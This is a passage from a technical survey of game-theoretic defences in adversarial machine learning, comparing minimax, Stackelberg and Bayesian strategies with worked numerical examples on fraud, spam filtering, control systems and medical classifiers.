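where the average is over legitimate transactions. Setting the derivative to zero shows that a share a/((1 − a)ℓ) of legitimate transactions should exceed G. In the data a = 0.172%, so for ℓ = 0.006 this share is about 29%.

Roussillon and Loiseau report that this strategy flags a €700 transaction with a probability of about 0.9, which implies a cap of about €70 on the fraudster's expected gain. A fraudster who saw the drawn threshold could choose an amount just below it and gain about €480 on average, if transactions were limited to €25,691, the largest amount in the data.

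The zero-sum assumption makes this solution possible. Apart from false alarms, whatever an attacker gains on a case, the defender loses, and vice versa. False alarms reduce only the defender's payoff, but the attacker can't influence that loss, so adding the same amount to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing any decision. The small number of types keeps the problem small. If every attacker had to start from a particular image and stay within its ε-ball, each image could count as a separate type, and the number of caps would grow with the number of images.

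### Squared loss and linear predictors

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a learner who announces a linear predictor w. For each input x, an attacker who wants the prediction to be z then chooses x̂ to minimise

(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖².

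The cheapest way to change the prediction is to move x along w. Balancing the two terms gives a manipulated prediction of

(w·x + κz)/(1 + κ), with κ = ‖w‖²/γ.

The result is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the attacker's target. If the honest prediction is 4, the target is 10 and κ = 1, the manipulated prediction is 7. Larger weights give the attacker more influence.

Substituting this formula removes the attacker from the problem. A change of variables turns the learner's task into minimising a sum of squares over the surface of a sphere. Although this problem isn't convex, its dual has the same optimal value because the objective is quadratic and the only constraint is spherical. Wei and colleagues' algorithm uses this property to find the global optimum by repeatedly solving linear equations with the same matrix.

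Stackelberg prediction games are NP-hard in general. This one is tractable because it combines a linear predictor with squared losses and a squared penalty on manipulation, which gives a formula for the attacker's response. A deep network would have no such formula. With labels of 0 and 1, the squared loss is half the full Brier score, so the payoff can measure a probability forecast, although a linear predictor may give values below 0 or above 1. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, because the attacker has its own targets.

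### Attack sets with finitely many corners

*Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) solves a game about control systems instead of classifiers. One example is a power grid attacked with false data. The defender chooses where to place each side of a safe region, and the controller must keep the system inside it. The attacker sees this region and chooses the limits of a set of possible disturbances, subject to a budget. The payoff is the safety margin, which is negative if the controller can't keep the system inside the region.

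The attacker's options divide into finitely many parts with flat sides, and within each part the margin is concave in the attacker's choice. A concave function on such a region reaches its minimum at a corner, so the defender only needs to consider the finite list of attacks at the corners. One linear program for each part of the defender's options then solves the game. If the margin were convex, the worst attack might not be on this list, because it could lie between corners.

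The defender has to prepare for every kind of attack at once. Suppose one design has margins of 3 and −1 against two kinds of attack, a second has −1 and 3, and a third has 1 and 1. Solving for each attack separately suggests a margin of 3, but the best single design guarantees only 1.

Concavity makes the reduction exact, but the number of corners can still be a problem. A box with 20 adjustable limits has about a million corners. The 3-SAT network above also has a worst perturbation at a corner of the cube, but finding that corner is hard.

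### Bounds in place of a solution

When nobody can solve a game exactly, bounds can still show how good a defence is. Let R(p) be the true worst-case loss of a defence p, and let V be the value of the game, which is the worst-case loss of the minimax strategy. Any attack on p gives a lower bound on R(p), and a certificate gives an upper bound. Since no defence has a worst-case loss below V, the certificate is also an upper bound on V.

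A lower bound on V requires an attack distribution Q that doesn't depend on the defence. If J(p′, Q) is the expected loss of any defence p′ against Q, then

min_(p′) J(p′, Q) ≤ V ≤ R(p) ≤ certificate for p.

In the earlier example, inputs are at −1 with label 0 (80% of the data) and at +1 with label 1 (20%), perturbations can be up to 1, and the loss is the full Brier score. A forecaster gives label 1 a probability of 0.05 at −1 and below, 0.30 at the origin, and 0.75 at +1 and above, and the probability is linear in between.

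| Calculation | Result | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack that moves every input 0.6 towards the origin | 0.17 | R(p) from below |
| Fixed distribution that moves all of label 1 and three quarters of label 0 to the origin | 0.30 | V and R(p) from below |
| Certificate that uses only the steepest slope, 0.45 | 0.60 | V and R(p) from above |

For the second row, label 1 makes up a quarter of the inputs at the origin. The best forecast there has a Brier score of 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375. These inputs are 80% of the data and the rest are easy to classify, so the average score is 0.30. For the third row, the slope limit allows the forecast for label 1 to rise to 0.50 on inputs with label 0 and to fall to 0.30 on those with label 1.

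The fixed distribution shows that no defence can have a worst-case loss below 0.30, so the attack that measured a loss of 0.17 was too weak to find this forecaster's worst case. A full move to the origin raises the measured loss to 0.34. A certificate that uses the smaller slope of 0.25 to the left of the origin lowers the upper bound to 0.34 as well, so the forecaster's worst-case loss is known exactly. It is at most 0.04 above the value of the game, which is in fact 0.32.

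With real data, the loss of one network trained against Q isn't a valid lower bound on V, because another network might achieve a lower loss. The exact minimum that Bhagoji and colleagues compute for the logarithmic loss avoids this problem.

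## When the attacker's aim is not the exact opposite of the defender's

The case for minimax play assumes that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most, that the list of attacks is complete, that both sides know the game, and that the worst case is the right one to prepare for. Real attackers often violate the first assumption. Someone who wants a hospital's model to assign high confidence to one false diagnosis doesn't care about the average size of its prediction sets. The minimax guarantee still holds against this attacker, but a defender who knows what the attacker wants can often do better.

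### What the minimax guarantee assumes

If p is a minimax strategy for the defender and v is the value of the game, then the expected loss J(p, q) is at most v for every strategy q on the attacker's list. This bound holds whatever the attacker is trying to achieve. The players' aims need to be opposed only for the claim that the defender can't expect a loss below v.

However, the guarantee applies only to the loss that the payoff table measures. In the prediction-set-size game, an attack that makes a model certain of a wrong diagnosis may shrink the set to that one label, which counts as a good result for the defender. The coverage constraint limits how often the true label can be missing, but a set of four wrong labels counts the same as a single wrong one. The defender can add a penalty for a single wrong label. If that penalty equals the loss from 50 extra labels, an attack that produces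 such a set for 2% of images adds 1 to the average loss. Even then, the guarantee limits only the average loss, and an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once.

The defender needs a complete list of attacks, since the inequality doesn't cover attacks outside it, but the game doesn't have to be common knowledge. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) calls the assumption of common knowledge "frequently unrealistic", which is a serious problem for anyone predicting an attacker's behaviour from an equilibrium. But a minimax defender needs to know only the defender's own losses, and an attacker who doesn't know them can't do more damage as a result.

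A defender can choose whether to prepare for the worst case, and doing so can make its predictions less precise when there is no attack. On TissueMNIST, the minimax classifier's prediction sets were smaller by about half a label per image under attack, but larger by 1.8 labels without one.

### Attackers with their own payoffs and costs

A non-zero-sum game has two payoff tables, one for the defender's loss and one for the attacker's gain. Unlike in a zero-sum game, different Nash equilibria can have different payoffs, and the defender's equilibrium strategy may do badly if the attacker doesn't play the strategy from the same equilibrium.

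Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that even ordinary adversarial training needs two objectives. The aim is to prevent wrong labels, but both players use a smooth substitute such as the logarithmic loss. Suitably scaled, this loss is an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering it limits the errors, but raising it need not cause any. Suppose there are ten labels and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the true label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The second gives the true label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. The logarithmic loss is 2.21 nats for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the first, which leaves the prediction correct.

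The paper's attack, BETA, takes each wrong label in turn, maximises the gap between its score and the true label's, and keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. The defender still minimises the logarithmic loss. On robust CIFAR-10 networks, BETA matched AutoAttack. The argument is weaker for uncertainty estimates, though. If the defender cares about the forecast's logarithmic loss, the first perturbation does more harm, and the zero-sum attacker is right to choose it.

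Attackers may also have costs that bring the defender no benefit. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, model a spam or malware filter that scores an input by f(x) = w·x + b and labels it by the sign. With labels y_i of +1 or −1 and original inputs x̂_i, the two players minimise

defender: (ρ_l/2)‖w‖² + Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i))

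attacker: (ρ_d/2) Σ_i ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² + Σ_i max(0, 1 + y_i f(x_i)).

The attacker's first term measures the effort of changing the inputs. The other terms aren't exact opposites either. When y_i f(x_i) is 0, the loss on x_i is 1 for both players, and when it is 2, the loss is 0 for the defender and 3 for the attacker.

Each player chooses the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the defender draws w and b and the attacker draws the altered inputs. An equilibrium exists if both expected costs are continuous, the permitted choices form compact convex sets, and each player's cost is quasi-convex in that player's own choice, so that its low-cost choices never split into separate regions. Strong enough penalties ρ_l and ρ_d can also make the equilibrium unique, but Rota Bulò and colleagues advise against raising them for that purpose, because a heavily penalised attacker barely changes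 the inputs and the defender learns too little from them.

They tested the resulting filter against attackers who ignored the equilibrium, knew the filter's weights exactly and made the most harmful change of a given size. With false alarms fixed at 1%, it detected more of the altered spam and malicious PDF files than a standard linear classifier did. An earlier non-zero-sum method without randomisation gave little or no improvement. But a method from a zero-sum game also improved detection, so these results don't show that the zero-sum assumption was too pessimistic. The researchers had also tuned every method on validation data under the same kind of attack, so the methods were partly prepared for it.

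### When defending pays

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, add the costs of attacking and the fact that most inputs may be clean. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. The attacker controls at most a share r_max of the inputs and may leave them alone. If the attacker perturbs a share ρ of all inputs, a model's accuracy is

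(1 − ρ)·acc + ρ·rob,

where acc is its accuracy on clean inputs and rob its accuracy under attack. Let Δacc be what adversarial training loses on clean inputs and Δrob what it gains under attack. If the two models cost the same to run, they are equally accurate at

ρ* = Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob),

and the defender should use the ordinary model whenever r_max is at most ρ*. For one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, this threshold is about 17%. For networks from a cheaper form of adversarial training, it is about 10%.

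These thresholds weight all errors equally, a choice that Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge is open to question. If an error on an attacked input is k times as harmful as one on a clean input, Δrob in the formula becomes kΔrob. With Δacc = 8 points and Δrob = 40, the threshold is 17% for k = 1 and 2% for k = 10. A hospital that fears confident false diagnoses may therefore have good reason to defend against rare attacks.

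The attacker gains R₊ from a success, loses R₋ from a failure and spends O on each attempt. Attacking pays only if the success rate is above

μ = (O + R₋)/(R₊ + R₋).

Suppose an attack would pay against the ordinary model but not against the adversarially trained one, and r_max is above ρ*. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which both sides mix. The defender uses the ordinary model with probability

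s = (rob₂ − 1 + μ)/Δrob,

where rob₂ is the trained model's accuracy under attack, and the attacker perturbs a share ρ* of all inputs.

As an invented example, suppose the ordinary model is right on 95% of clean inputs and 5% of attacked ones, and the trained model is right on 87% and 45%. With R₊ = 10, R₋ = 20 and O = 1, attacking is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. At equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary model 37.5% of the time, the attacker perturbs one in six of all inputs, and overall accuracy is 80%. If the attacker controls half of the inputs, they perturb a third of those.

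Each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. A harsher penalty for failed attacks raises μ, so the defender can use the ordinary model more often, but the equilibrium rate of attack stays the same. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such equilibria matter much in practice. Attackers currently risk little, so μ is close to zero and they attack whenever they can.

### When the defender commits first

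In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy before the attacker responds. If mixed strategies are allowed, committing first doesn't change the value of a zero-sum game, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

Announcing a strategy first can change the outcome a lot when the attacker's aim is not the exact opposite of the defender's. In the example above, suppose the defender announces that it will use the ordinary model with probability just below 37.5%. The attack's success rate falls just below 70%, so attacking is no longer worthwhile and the attacker leaves every input alone. Accuracy rises from 80% to about 90%, even though the defender's mix is almost the same as in the equilibrium. This outcome isn't stable when both sides move at once, because a defender who expects no attacks would switch to the ordinary model.

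The defender has to be right about the attacker's costs. An attacker who wanted only errors and had no costs would perturb every input within reach. Against such an attacker, the minimax defence is to always use the adversarially trained model.

| Defence | Attacker who needs 70% success | Attacker without costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model only | 87% | 66% |
| Ordinary model just under 37.5% of the time | 90% | 60% |

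Knowing the attacker's costs is worth three points of accuracy here, and being wrong about them costs six.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows that a defender who commits first never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, if an indifferent attacker makes the choice the defender prefers. An attacker who observes the defender's mixed strategy can respond without knowing the defender's payoffs, but the defender needs to know the attacker's. When the attacker can't observe the strategy, each needs to know the other's payoffs.

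An example from research on placing guards, as at Los Angeles airport, shows how "minimax" becomes ambiguous outside zero-sum games. A single guard protects three targets that are equally attractive to an attacker, but catching the attacker is worth 1 to the defender at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. To minimise the attacker's best chance of success, the defender should guard each target a third of the time. To maximise the defender's own guaranteed expected payoff, the guard should cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. This raises the guarantee from 0.33 to 0.55 but lets the attacker succeed 82% of the time at the third target instead of 67%. A hospital may face the same choice between making confident false diagnoses as rare as possible and limiting its own total loss.

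### Putting probabilities on the attacker's choices

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can assign probabilities to them. In a Bayesian game, such as Roussillon and Loiseau's model of fraud, both sides know how common each type of attacker is. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) rejects this shared knowledge as unrealistic too. Its alternative, adversarial risk analysis, solves the problem only from the defender's side. If π is the defender's probability distribution over attacks, the defender minimises

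E_(q∼π)[J(θ, q)]

over classifiers θ, where a minimax defender would minimise the maximum over q. A Bayesian defender has no need to randomise, because a lottery's expected loss under π is an average of its members' losses and can't be below the smallest of them.

The defender can estimate the probability of each attack by simulation. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) simulates many attackers with different gains, costs and beliefs about the classifier, and finds the best attack for each. The share of simulated attackers that choose an attack serves as its probability, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an observed input is malicious.

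As an invented example, suppose 10% of transactions are fraudulent. Fraudsters would naturally make 70% of theirs large, and honest customers make 20% of theirs large. Fraudsters may disguise large transactions as small ones. The probability of fraud is then:

| Share of large frauds disguised | Small transaction | Large transaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 28% |
| 60% | 9% | 13% |
| All | 12% | 0% |

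If the defender knew the fraudsters' payoffs completely, it would know exactly what each of them does and might take its forecast from the last row. That forecast gives a large transaction no chance of being fraudulent, so a single fraudster who didn't use a disguise would cause an infinite logarithmic loss. The forecast in the middle row avoids this infinite loss.

The hardest part is modelling what attackers believe about the classifier. Their beliefs depend on what they think the defender believes about them, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information and use a deliberately vague distribution there, but the model still depends on judgement.

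### Bayesian defences under entropy attacks

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, extend the approach to neural networks. They model the attacker as a stochastic channel p(x′ | x, θ), the probability that input x arrives as x′ when the network has weights θ. The network is Bayesian, so it averages its forecasts over a probability distribution on its weights.

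A reactive defence uses the channel after training. It infers which clean inputs could have led to x′ and averages the forecasts for them. In the version they tested, the defender has to keep the whole training set available for this. A proactive defence uses the channel during training and minimises

E_θ [ Σ_i E_(x′∼p(·|x_i,θ)) [ −log p(y_i | x′, θ) ] ]

plus a penalty that keeps the distribution of the weights close to its starting point. Adversarial training is a limiting case, in which the channel always produces the worst perturbation and the weights have a single value.

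The experiments include an attack that maximises the entropy of the forecast. The results are for MNIST digits with an L₂ limit of 2. Logarithmic loss is in nats, and equal probabilities for all ten digits would give a loss of 2.30.

| Defence | Accuracy: clean, entropy attack, PGD | Logarithmic loss: clean, entropy attack, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96%, 89%, 6% | 0.12, 0.41, 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87%, 79%, 14% | 2.82, 3.24, 14.90 |
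| One-step attacks with added noise | 96%, 93%, 67% | 0.37, 0.81, 3.56 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97%, 94%, 70% | 0.22, 0.43, 2.88 |
| Learned attacker | 96%, 93%, 60% | 0.38, 0.81, 4.64 |
| Reactive, updating its weights | 89%, 88%, 81% | 3.46, 3.38, 4.10 |

Training on a mixture of attacks raised accuracy under the entropy attack by five points but did not improve the forecasts, whose loss was 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the undefended network. The large gains came under PGD, but even there every defence's forecasts were worse than assigning equal probability to every digit. The reactive defence had the highest accuracy under PGD, but its forecasts were worse than equal probabilities even on clean images.

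Adversarial training used only clean images and one-step attacks, so its 14% under PGD doesn't show how a network trained on PGD would have done. The noisy one-step defence used the same proportions of clean and attacked images but reached 67%, which is evidence that randomness in the channel helps.

In another test, Arce and colleagues mixed the digits with pictures of clothing. They attacked the digits to cause errors and raise the entropy, and the clothing to lower it. The defender then discarded the more uncertain half of the images. At every attack strength, networks trained on the mixture of attacks or against the learned attacker were more accurate on the remaining images than the reactive defences.

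The Bayesian defences did better at predicting wine quality from chemical measurements. Under the entropy attack, the typical error was 15.63 without a defence, 6.70 with one-step adversarial training, 1.12 with the mixture and 0.89 with the learned attacker.

### Minimax and Bayesian choices compared

A Bayesian defence depends on the accuracy of its prior probabilities, while the minimax guarantee holds against every listed attacker. Suppose a hospital has two classifiers and fears two attacks, one that inflates the prediction sets and one that produces confident false diagnoses. The table gives invented losses per image.

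| | No attack | Inflating attack | Forging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Classifier 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If the hospital uses classifier 1 with probability p, its expected loss is 4 + 4p under the inflating attack and 6 − 4p under the forging attack. These are equal at p = 1/4, so the hospital's minimax strategy is to use classifier 1 a quarter of the time, which keeps its expected loss to at most 5.

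Now suppose the hospital believes that 90% of images are clean, 2% are inflated and 8% are forged. The expected loss is 0.90 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 1.22 for classifier 1 and 1.80 + 0.08 + 0.48 = 2.36 for classifier 2, so the Bayesian choice is always to use classifier 1.

| Defence | Loss if the beliefs are right | Loss if every image is inflated | Loss if every image is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 2.08 | 5 | 5 |
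| Bayesian | 1.22 | 8 | 2 |
| Even mix | 1.79 | 6 | 4 |

The Bayesian defence is better if the beliefs are roughly right, and also if the attacker only ever wants to forge diagnoses. It is worse if inflating attacks are much commoner than the hospital thinks. Classifier 1 remains the better of the two as long as

(share clean) + 4 × (share forged) > 4 × (share inflated),

so without forgeries the hospital should switch once more than 20% of images are inflated.

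Past attacks may be a poor guide to these shares, because they show what attackers did against the old defence. An attacker who notices that the hospital now relies on classifier 1 might switch to inflating the sets. If the hospital assumes that half of the images are inflated and half are forged, both classifiers have an expected loss of 5. This split is the attacker's equilibrium strategy in the zero-sum game. The minimax mix is then also a best response to the hospital's beliefs, although those beliefs rule out clean images.

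The hospital can also use its beliefs to minimise the expected loss while capping the worst-case loss. With a cap of 6, the best choice is the even mix. Compared with the Bayesian defence, its expected loss is 0.57 higher if the beliefs are right, but its loss is 2 lower if every image is inflated.
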